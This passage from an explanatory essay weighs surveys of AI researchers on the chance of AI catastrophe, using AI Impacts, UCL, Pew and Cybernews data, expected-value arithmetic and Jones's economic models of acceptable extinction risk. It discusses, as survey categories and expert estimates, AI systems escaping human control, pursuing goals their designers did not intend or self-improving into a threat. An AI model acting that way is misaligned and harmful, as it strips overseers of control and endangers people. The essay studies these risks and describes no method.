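The means agree much less well. The five-outcome question produced a mean of 9% for "extremely bad", while the direct questions produced means between 14% and 19% from almost the same people. The five-outcome figure should be at least as high as the others, apart from any disasters that weaker systems might cause, because that question assumes HLMI and isn't limited to extinction or disempowerment.

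Grace (2022) noticed another oddity in the previous round. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment because people failed to control AI was 10%, "weirdly more" than the 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers, and with about 150 answers to each version, the gap could have been due to chance. But it appeared again in 2023, when the means were 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for AI in general, a gap of 3.2 points. Given the number of answers that year, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 1.2 points.

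These inconsistencies suggest that many people came up with a figure on the spot, perhaps a higher one when the wording reminded them of a particular danger. But unfamiliarity may not be the only reason for their concern. Respondents who had thought more about AI's risks gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability, although people who are already worried may be more likely to think about the subject.

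Because researchers disagree so much about catastrophe, Grace and colleagues conclude only that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that it is either certain or implausible. That would be true whether the researchers' answers came from careful reasoning or from guesswork.

One way to get more considered estimates is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the rest of the group's responses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round study of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. They judged that five would exceed 10% if practical measures were taken to reduce the risks.

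Experts can evidently still assign substantial probabilities to disaster after several rounds. But the study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The study also covered only harms, so it can't show whether people who reconsider their fears keep equally high hopes.

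## The view that researchers are mostly optimists with nearer worries

A second reading is that most researchers expect AI to do good and worry mainly about problems people can already see, such as disinformation, misuse and lost jobs. On this reading, they will estimate the chance of extinction if asked in a survey, but they don't spend much time thinking about it.

A team at University College London (UCL) makes the fullest case for this view. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology, whose effects depend on who uses it and for what. They say "a few powerful voices" dominate the public debate and draw attention to extreme promises and threats. Their evidence is a survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which they believe is the largest so far.

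### What 4,260 researchers worried about most

The UCL team found its participants through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The team listed 165,226 people who had posted papers there on AI, machine learning, computer vision or language processing between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024 it emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment. It analysed 4,260 completed surveys.

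These respondents are a broader group than the authors whom AI Impacts surveys. They include scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study its effects, though three-quarters said their jobs mostly involved AI. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The respondents came from 92 countries, but the team offered the survey only in English.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 answers they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they invited. They accept that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical of the field. The survey may therefore have attracted unusually worried or unusually enthusiastic researchers.

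When asked about the balance of AI's risks and benefits, 87% of researchers said the benefits outweighed the risks or the two were balanced, and 9% said the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

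The 87% includes people who think the risks are as large as the benefits, so the share who expect more benefit than risk is smaller. The 9% is more informative, and it is low even compared with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which up to 32% of respondents were net pessimists. The difference could come from the questions, since the UCL team asked about AI in general and AI Impacts asked about HLMI. Researchers may be comfortable with the AI they work on but much less sure about machines that can do everything.

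The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The question didn't suggest any particular danger, and people answered in their own words. The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into categories, placing each answer in up to three of them. These are some of the results:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
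| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety in general | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth out of 50 categories. More researchers worried about exaggerated claims about AI than about an AI catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues present this result as a correction to what they see as the AI safety field's focus on distant, speculative dangers.

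The ranking depends partly on how the team drew its categories. Five categories in the table could cover fears about losing control of advanced AI: existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety in general, and disempowerment. Their shares add up to 12%, but one answer could count towards three categories, so between 4% and 12% of people named at least one of the five. At the top of that range, they would outnumber those who named malicious use. But worries about how people use AI can be combined too, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of four such worries (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use).

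Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, makes a similar point in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* She writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. She still concludes that such fears are a small part of the picture, and even the 12% figure supports that conclusion.

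Karanam also notes that few people who worried about misuse described a specific case. Someone who wrote about "bad actors" may have meant email fraud or a terrorist with an engineered virus, so the table can't show how many people in its top two rows had a catastrophe in mind.

### Concern ratings in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts' own surveys also support the claim that nearer problems worry researchers most. AI Impacts asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, came first both times. In 2023, 86% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, as Grace and colleagues found, and Portfolio reports 83% for 2024. Portfolio also gives the 2024 figures for several of the other scenarios:

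| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern, 2024 |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups gain powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 69–72% |
| AI increases inequality | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |
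| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey ranked false information far above an AI with the wrong goals as a concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers complaints that the survey's approach tilts the results towards alarm. Such a bias would favour the opposite ranking, so the result is strong evidence for this one.

The ratings give much less support to the claim that catastrophe hardly concerns researchers. The UCL team found that 3.4% named existential risk as their main worry and 4.0% named alignment and control, but more than 40% of AI Impacts' respondents thought the last two scenarios in the table deserved at least substantial concern. Much of this gap is due to the question formats. Respondents who rate scenarios separately can express strong concern about all eleven, while those asked for their main worry can name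 only one. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, at least a third of participants expressed substantial concern or more about each scenario.

The scenarios near the top of the table are more familiar than those at the bottom, and people rather than machines cause most of them, but not all of them are minor compared with extinction. Roughly seven in ten respondents thought AI's help to dangerous groups deserved substantial or extreme concern, and such a group could kill a very large number of people with an engineered virus.

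### Surveys that ask for one overall answer

Other teams have asked AI experts for a single verdict instead of probabilities. In 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, surveyed 1,013 people it described as AI experts, and it published the results in 2025. Portfolio reports that 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. Pew defined experts broadly. According to PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing*, they lived in the United States, did work or research related to AI, and had been authors or presenters at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024. That could include a company employee presenting a product as well as a scientist presenting research, and many people in both groups earn their living from AI's success.

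In the newest and smallest survey, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a very good or fairly good effect on humanity in the long run, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. The remaining 22.4% gave none of these answers.

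In this survey, 48.5% is 50 people and 9.7% is ten. Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 researchers at random from the whole field, the true share of optimists could easily be between 39% and 58%. The actual uncertainty is greater, because participants chose whether to take part and Playtech doesn't explain how Cybernews found them. The result is a poor basis for claiming that optimism has declined since the earlier surveys.

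| Survey | People questioned | Hopeful answer | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,704 authors at leading AI venues | Good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad | 68% |
| UCL, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | Benefits outweigh or balance risks | 87% |
| Pew, 2024 | 1,013 experts living in the United States | Positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% |
| Cybernews, 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | Very or fairly good effect in the long run | 48.5% |

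The range from 48.5% to 87% mostly reflects the different questions and groups, and shouldn't be read as a trend. Wherever both figures are available, hopeful answers were well ahead of negative ones. In the Cybernews survey, for example, 48.5% gave a hopeful answer and 29.1% a negative one. The claim that researchers lean towards optimism therefore doesn't depend on how AI Impacts worded its questions or found its participants.

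### Why a main worry is not a probability

The second half of this reading, that researchers see catastrophe as a side issue, is harder to defend. The UCL team's question about worries measures what comes to mind first, not how likely researchers think any outcome is.

Consider a researcher who gives the five outcomes, from best to worst, probabilities of 20%, 45%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Her "extremely bad" outcome is human extinction. She also thinks AI is 90% likely to cause serious harm through misinformation within ten years. She could answer three survey questions as follows:

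| Question | Her answer | How a headline might describe her |
|---|---|---|
| What is your overall view of AI's future? | Optimistic | An optimist |
| What one thing most worries you about AI? | Misinformation | Unconcerned about extinction |
| How likely is an extremely bad outcome? | 5% | One of the many experts who see a risk of extinction |

She holds the same beliefs throughout. The first and third descriptions are fair, but the second is wrong because she was allowed to name only one worry and chose something other than extinction.

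She has good reasons to put misinformation first, though none of them lowers her 5% estimate for extinction. She thinks serious harm from misinformation is 18 times as likely as extinction, she expects it sooner, and she may be able to do something about it in her own work.

Her main worry may not be the danger she considers most serious overall. Suppose she counts the harm from misinformation as 1 unit and extinction as 100. Multiplying each by its probability gives 0.9 for misinformation and 5 for extinction, so extinction weighs more. If she counted extinction as only 10 units, the result for extinction would be 0.5, and misinformation would weigh more. Her answer about worries doesn't show which of these judgements she would make.

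The same problem affects the whole survey. If all the UCL team's respondents had put the chance of extinction at 5%, 3.4% of them could still have named existential risk as their main worry. The same could have happened if everyone else had put the chance at zero. Portfolio makes the same objection to using the 3% against AI Impacts' findings. A person can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about other problems day to day.

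The gap between the two surveys may be partly due to their subjects, because the UCL team let respondents decide what "AI" meant instead of specifying HLMI. Of the UCL respondents, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't). But 5% is still very low, so the difference in subject can't explain much of the gap. It probably matters more that respondents could name only one worry.

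O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that the AI Impacts survey, by asking researchers for probabilities, treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and leaves little room for other ways of thinking about risk. That is a good reason not to treat a researcher's 5% as a measurement of the danger. But the UCL team never asked how likely catastrophe was, so the answers about worries can't replace those estimates.

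A probability also doesn't show how much someone worries. A researcher may give extinction a 5% chance in a survey and not think about it again for a year. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds it contradictory to combine high probabilities with lower concern, since a 10% chance of human extinction would seem to call for extreme concern.

The 2024 results suggest that perhaps only a few people contradicted themselves in this way. Of the respondents, 51% gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and 46% expressed substantial or extreme concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals. If the same people had answered both questions, as few as 5% of them could have given the high probability without that concern. The true share may be larger, but some of those people could still have been consistent, because the concern question covered only the next thirty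 years, while the general question about extinction set no time limit.

### What a single verdict leaves out

A question about AI's overall effect has a different weakness. The answers don't show how likely researchers think a disaster is. The 56% who told Pew they expect a positive effect could include one researcher who sees no chance of disaster, another who gives extinction a 5% chance, and a third who thinks AI has a 60% chance of bringing great prosperity and a 40% chance of killing everyone.

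The 2023 AI Impacts survey found such differences among optimists. Nearly half of its net optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The Pew result is also limited as evidence about humanity's long-run future because it concerns one country and stops after twenty years. Someone who expected two good decades followed by a catastrophe could have answered "positive".

Researchers can be optimistic about AI without thinking it will be safe if left alone. O'Donovan and colleagues note that the experts in Pew's survey shared the public's wish for more regulation. In the UCL survey, two-thirds of respondents wanted AI's creators to answer for what their systems do in use.

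Researchers look more divided when a survey measures risks and benefits separately. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), who grouped respondents with similar answers. The largest group, at 40.9%, was "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 20.6% were in the mainly positive group. The study covered social risks in general, so it doesn't show that the ambivalent scientists feared extinction. But it suggests that many researchers who would call themselves optimists if they had to choose one word also expect serious harm.

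### Hope, worry and probability in one survey

Cybernews put all three kinds of question to the same people, which is the best test, and its results resemble the invented researcher's answers. Almost half of the 103 respondents expected a good long-run effect. Asked for the biggest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. Another 28.2% chose effects on society, such as the concentration of power, and 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend. But Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance.

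Respondents who gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance therefore outnumbered those who chose unintended goals as the main risk by at least two to one. Some of those who didn't choose unintended goals may have expected people to cause the catastrophe, for instance with biological weapons. The group that gave at least 10% was also larger than the 29.1% who expected a negative effect overall, so at least about a tenth of respondents saw a substantial chance of catastrophe without expecting AI to do more harm than good. The published percentages don't show whether these people were optimists or gave one of the remaining answers.

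The survey also makes it harder to separate nearer worries from catastrophic ones. Cybernews asked whether an AI system able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within the next five years. Of the respondents, 30.4% called this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% not plausible at all. By October 2026, more than two years after the UCL team collected its answers, 22.3% of the Cybernews respondents believed that AGI already existed and 24.3% expected it within two years. If they are right, a catastrophe caused by AGI could happen as soon as many of the harms that the UCL team describes as near- or medium-term.

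## The view that the chance of catastrophe outweighs the likely good

Some people accept that most AI researchers expect more good than harm but find no comfort in it. They argue that a researcher's optimism should not reassure others if that researcher also gives human extinction a 5% or 10% chance, because nobody would be left to recover or learn from the mistake.

About eight billion people are alive, so a 5% chance of extinction means an expected 400 million deaths. Doctors would never prescribe a drug that killed one patient in twenty for a mild complaint, however much it helped the other nineteen. They might prescribe it for a disease that would otherwise be fatal, so the argument also depends on what people stand to gain.

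The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledged that researchers in the 2023 survey don't see catastrophe as the default outcome, but he thought their estimates of its chance were high enough that "we should be willing to make big investments and sacrifices" to reduce the risk. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, went further, telling the Los Angeles Times that "we need to stop AI now."

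Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, gave one of the most widely reported estimates. In September 2026 he wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance of that at more than 10% within the next decade. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Hubinger also said that "the risk from present models is low", so his estimate is about future systems.

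Hubinger estimates how likely extinction is. Whether that danger outweighs the likely good also depends on how bad extinction would be compared with how good success would be.

### Likely to be good, or good in expectation

Good outcomes from HLMI could be more likely than bad ones without HLMI being good in expectation, because expected value depends on how good or bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. The impact score takes both into account.

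Suppose a bet offers a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. Someone who takes it once will probably win. But its expected value is 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $2,000, or −$110, so someone who kept taking it would lose an average of $110 per bet.

A net pessimist can still think that HLMI is good in expectation. A researcher who gives 40% to "extremely good" and 60% to "on balance bad" thinks a bad outcome is more likely than a good one, but her impact score under the standard weights is positive (0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20).

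The 68% of respondents who were net optimists in 2023 said only that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The five-outcome question didn't cover how much better or worse one outcome would be than another, so their answers don't show how many of them also thought the likely good outweighed the chance of catastrophe.

Expected value may even be too lenient a test here. A gambler who loses one good bet can make up the loss on later ones, but humanity couldn't recover from extinction. Many people would therefore want better odds than break-even.

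### How bad the worst outcome would have to be

The standard impact score counts an extremely bad outcome as exactly as bad as an extremely good one is good. The survey means can show how much worse it would have to be for the score to fall to zero. The first step is to add up the other four outcomes:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (weight +2) | +0.48 | +0.46 |
| On balance good (+1) | +0.26 | +0.29 |
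| More or less neutral (0) | 0 | 0 |
| On balance bad (−1) | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| **Total without the worst outcome** | **+0.57** | **+0.57** |
| Mean probability of "extremely bad" | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The score reaches zero when the probability of "extremely bad" times the size of its weight equals 0.57. For 2023, the weight would have to be 0.57 ÷ 0.09, or about 6.3. "Extremely good" has a weight of 2, so the worst outcome would have to be about 3.2 times as bad as the best one is good. For 2022, the weight would have to be 0.57 ÷ 0.14, or about 4.1, which is only about twice the weight of the best outcome.

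The published means are rounded, so the true break-even multiple could be anywhere from 2.9 to 3.5 for 2023 and from 1.9 to 2.2 for 2022.

These multiples also depend on counting an "on balance good" outcome as half as good as an extremely good one. If an extremely good outcome were so much better that the middle outcomes hardly counted, only the two extremes would matter, and the multiples would be 23 ÷ 9 (about 2.6) for 2023 and 24 ÷ 14 (about 1.7) for 2022.

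The break-even point varies by researcher. A researcher who gives the five outcomes probabilities of 20%, 45%, 20%, 10% and 5%, from best to worst, would have a negative score only if she thought extinction was more than 7.5 times as bad as flourishing is good. Someone who gives "extremely bad" no probability has no break-even point.

It is unclear whether extinction would be more than three times as bad as flourishing would be good. Many people would immediately say that it would, but flourishing could also bring enormous benefits, such as an end to poverty and most disease. Counting future generations doesn't settle the question. Extinction would prevent all their lives and lasting flourishing would improve them, so a longer future makes extinction worse and flourishing better.

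Another objection is that the chance of catastrophe is overstated. The Los Angeles Times reports that optimists expect testing and monitoring to let people prevent catastrophes. They point out that earlier fears, such as overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug, mostly didn't come true because people fixed the problems as they arose. They also argue that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world.

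If these arguments brought the 2023 mean for "extremely bad" down to 1%, and the other eight percentage points moved to "more or less neutral", the break-even multiple would rise to about 28. But the record of past scares is weaker evidence than it looks, because no one would be left to record a human extinction. Researchers who gave a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe had also presumably allowed for people's ability to fix problems.

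### How much risk faster growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses an economic model to examine how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. He presents the model as a way to see what the answer depends on, and calls the risk figures he puts into it "completely made up".

In the simplest version, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but also carries a fixed chance that AI kills everyone. Society decides how many years to use it. If people survive those years, they stop using it and keep their new standard of living permanently.

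Jones first values a year of life at $250,000, which he takes as typical for the United States. Annual consumption there is about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

If the extinction risk is 1% a year, one more year of AI costs 1% × 6, or 6% of annual consumption, and brings a gain of 10%, so people should go ahead. At a risk of 2% a year, the cost is 12%, and they should never start. The cost equals the gain at a risk of 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year, which adds up to about a 15% chance of extinction over a decade.

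As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, so each year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. At a risk of 1% a year, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss from continuing (1% × 10) then equals the 10% gain in consumption.

How soon they reach that point depends on the "curvature of utility", which describes how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. Jones measures it with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so there is a limit to how much consumption can improve life. On Jones's scale, being dead counts as 0 and a year of life today as 6. With γ at 2, even unlimited wealth could raise the value of that year to no more than 7.

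The case where γ is 1 works as follows:

1. The value of a year of life, as a multiple of annual consumption, starts at 6 and rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. To reach 10, the logarithm must rise by 4.
2. Consumption must therefore grow by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55.
3. At 10% a year, compounded continuously, that takes 40 years.
4. The chance of surviving 40 years at a risk of 1% a year is *e*^(−0.4), or about 67%.

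People in this example should accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction in return for a two-in-three chance of being 55 times richer. On Jones's scale, a year of life would be worth 10 if they survived, so its expected value with AI would be 0.67 × 10 = 6.7, compared with 6 without AI.

Higher curvature changes the result dramatically, even though the risk is still 1% a year:

| Curvature (γ) | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
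|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Two people could therefore agree about the size of the risk and still disagree about whether to take it, because one expects great wealth to improve life much more than the other does. Jones adds that poor people have more to gain from higher consumption, so they should be more willing to gamble than rich people. But extinction would kill both groups, and neither could opt out of a gamble the other chose.

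A later model, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), supports the cautious answer for most levels of curvature. It considers a planner who tries to do the best for society as a whole. If curvature is above 1, this planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, but the acceptable long-run risks are still "rather small". Low curvature therefore does not always justify accepting a risk as high as Jones's 33%.

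One commenter in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objects that Jones leaves out the vast future that extinction would destroy. The objection is only partly fair to Jones's simple model, which counts benefits and losses indefinitely for a constant population. A longer future increases the loss from extinction, but it also gives people longer to enjoy their higher consumption, so these effects cancel out. The objection is stronger if the population could grow far larger, because the simple model gives no extra weight to that possibility.

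### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's cautious results assume that the only benefit of AI is more consumption. If AI also helped people live longer, the acceptable risk could be much higher. In slides from a later talk, Jones (2025) gives an example in which γ is 3, the most cautious case in the table above. In that example, people would accept an extinction risk of about 25% if AI halved death rates.

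Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Someone who already has three televisions gains little from a fourth, but an extra decade of life lets her keep enjoying everything she has. From her point of view, dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are both deaths, so she can trade one risk directly against the other.

An example with invented figures gives the same 25%. Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and value each future year 1% less than the one before. Their remaining life is then worth 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years at full value. If AI halves the death rate, their remaining life is worth 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.01), or about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth about the same as a certain 50, so they should accept any one-off extinction risk below 25%.

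This argument is most persuasive to people who care mainly about those alive today. Jones finds that large risks can be acceptable even when people discount the future very little. But someone who also wants humanity to continue has a reason to treat deaths from extinction differently from deaths from cancer, because only extinction would mean that no one was ever born again.

Jones's scale can also replace the arbitrary weights in the impact score. If γ is 1, a 55-fold rise in consumption raises a year of life from 6 to 10, a gain of 4, while extinction takes away all 6. Extinction is then 1.5 times as bad as success is good. The other two rows below use the same method:

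| What an extremely good outcome brings | Gain | Loss from extinction | Loss ÷ gain | Score with 2022 answers | Score with 2023 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 times the consumption, γ = 1 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | Positive | Positive |
| Unlimited consumption, γ = 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | Negative | Negative |
| Half the death rate, as in the example above | 17 | 50 | 3 | Negative | Too close to call |

These scores are only rough, because the middle outcomes still count half as much, for good or bad, as an extremely good one. But they show that the same survey answers can support either conclusion. Whether the average researcher's forecast makes HLMI a good gamble depends partly on how much people value wealth, longer lives and the survival of humanity, and expertise in machine learning gives researchers no special authority on what to value.

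### The pace researchers prefer

If most researchers thought the danger outweighed the likely good, they might be expected to want AI to advance more slowly. AI Impacts asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI* gives the results from 675 respondents, and Portfolio reports those for December 2024:

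| Preferred pace | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% | About 25% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Somewhat or much faster | 38% | 34% |

In 2023, 23% chose "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster", so slightly more people wanted a faster pace than a slower one. A year later, the two groups were equal at 34%. The share who wanted a much slower pace almost doubled, but the total share who wanted any slowdown didn't grow. Some people who wanted a modest slowdown may have come to want a much larger one, although the survey didn't follow the same people across both years.

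In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance, but only 34% wanted a slower pace. If the people who answered the two questions held similar views, at least 17% of researchers saw that much risk and still didn't want to slow down, which is a third or more of those who saw that much risk.

Some of these researchers may have thought that AI's benefits justified the risk, as Jones's more permissive examples suggest. Others may have doubted that a slower pace would make AI any safer. None of them can have been worrying that more reckless competitors would overtake the careful ones, because they were asked to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

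Mowshowitz suggests another explanation, that the answer depends on when people expect AGI. If AGI could plausibly arrive within about ten years, he thinks slowing down now makes sense. If it is more likely to take ten to 25 years, he would keep roughly the current pace and prepare to slow down later. If it is almost certainly more than 25 years away, and people also think the nearer dangers are overblown, he thinks they could reasonably speed up for now.

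The 2023 forecasts partly fit this explanation. Respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, long after the five years in the question. But Grace and colleagues report that it also gave a 10% chance by 2027, so the group as a whole didn't think HLMI was safely distant. By the 2024 round, the date for a 50% chance had moved five years closer. On Mowshowitz's reasoning, that should have increased support for slowing down, but only the "much slower" group grew.

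A researcher can therefore want AI to advance at its current pace or faster without thinking the risk is small, and can want it to slow down without thinking AI will do more harm than good. In the small Cybernews survey of October 2026, almost 40% of respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech, and almost half expected AI's effect to be good in the long run.

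### Wide support for safety research

Researchers agree much more about research to make AI safer. AI Impacts defined this as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, as opposed to improving what AI can do. It asked how much society should prioritise such research compared with the present:

| Survey | Wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 49% |
| 2022 | 68% |
| 2023 | 70% |
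| 2024 | 72% |

The first three figures come from Grace and colleagues, and the last from Portfolio. AI Impacts' own results page gives 69% for 2022. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the rise between those years is still much too large to be due to chance in who replied. Most of the change came before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and support has grown only slightly since.

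People can support safety research whether or not they think the risks of advanced AI outweigh the benefits. Suppose this research halved the 2023 mean for "extremely bad" to 4.5% and moved the other 4.5 points to "more or less neutral". The break-even multiple would double from about 3.2 to 6.3, so HLMI would be a better gamble for someone who already favoured it and might become acceptable to someone who didn't.

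Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about public spending, even though large risks are acceptable in some versions of his earlier model. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from how much people will pay to avoid other dangers. Those choices imply that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger from AI falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked. In most of the scenarios he considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile, even without counting any benefit to future generations.

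Researchers who support safety research as a whole don't necessarily see every part of it as urgent. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, most respondents thought Stuart Russell's problem of machines that follow instructions too literally was very important, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

### Public estimates and reasons for staying

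Several researchers at leading AI companies have publicly put the chance of catastrophe well above the 2023 survey's median of 5%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* lists three of these estimates and the conditions attached to them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

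| Researcher | Chance of human extinction | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Next ten years | None reported |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None reported | None reported |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

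These figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods and conditions. Spread evenly over time, 10% in ten years is about 1% a year, and 70% in three years is about 33% a year. In Jones's simple model, where AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, the dividing line was about 1.7% a year. Williams's figure is far above that line. A risk of exactly 10% over a decade would fall below it, but Hubinger said "more than 10%", and anything above about 15% would exceed it.

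Other warnings don't give a probability. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a longstanding AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" that people will soon lose control of AI disastrously and permanently. A "meaningful risk" could mean a 2% or a 40% chance, so his warning can't be compared with survey answers.

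The nonprofit Palisade Research asked some people who give such high estimates why they would work for companies that are building the technology, in filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nanda answered that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, Smartmania reports.

His answer compares the world with and without his work, so he could still think it would be better if nobody built advanced AI. Suppose he expects his company and others to build it whether or not he stays. If his leaving would raise the chance of extinction from 10% to 10.01%, staying would prevent an average of 800,000 deaths among the eight billion people alive today.

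The weak point in this reasoning is the claim that the work reduces the risk overall. A safety researcher may also help a company release more powerful systems sooner or appear more careful than it is. Her salary also depends on her answer. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers of her interview to be suspicious because the company pays her.

Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no company or country could solve the problem alone, according to Common Dreams. Irving told Reuters that companies that blame their failure to stop on a lack of coordination are overstating the difficulty and could stop on their own.

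These interviews can show how some people justify their choices, but not how common such views are. Palisade found participants through its own contacts, and those who agreed were mainly people with something to say. Researchers who see little danger had less reason to take part. Palisade acknowledges that members of safety teams were overrepresented. It had published only 12 of its 22 interviews when Smartmania described the series.

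## The view that the question's format produces much of the spread

Some researchers may have had no view on the long-run impact of HLMI before they answered a survey question that called for five percentages. If so, the question itself could have produced some of the mixture of hope and fear in their answers. Critics have several reasons to suspect this, and some are much stronger than others.

### Five outcomes to share out

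People tend to spread probability evenly over the categories a question offers, which psychologists call **partition dependence**. Fox and Rottenstreich demonstrated it in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003) by asking two groups about the same event in different words. They asked one group how likely Sunday was to be hotter than any other day of the coming week. That wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday will be the hottest day or it won't), so someone with no idea might start from 50%. They asked the other group how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. That wording suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, so someone with no idea might start from about 14%. The first group gave higher probabilities.

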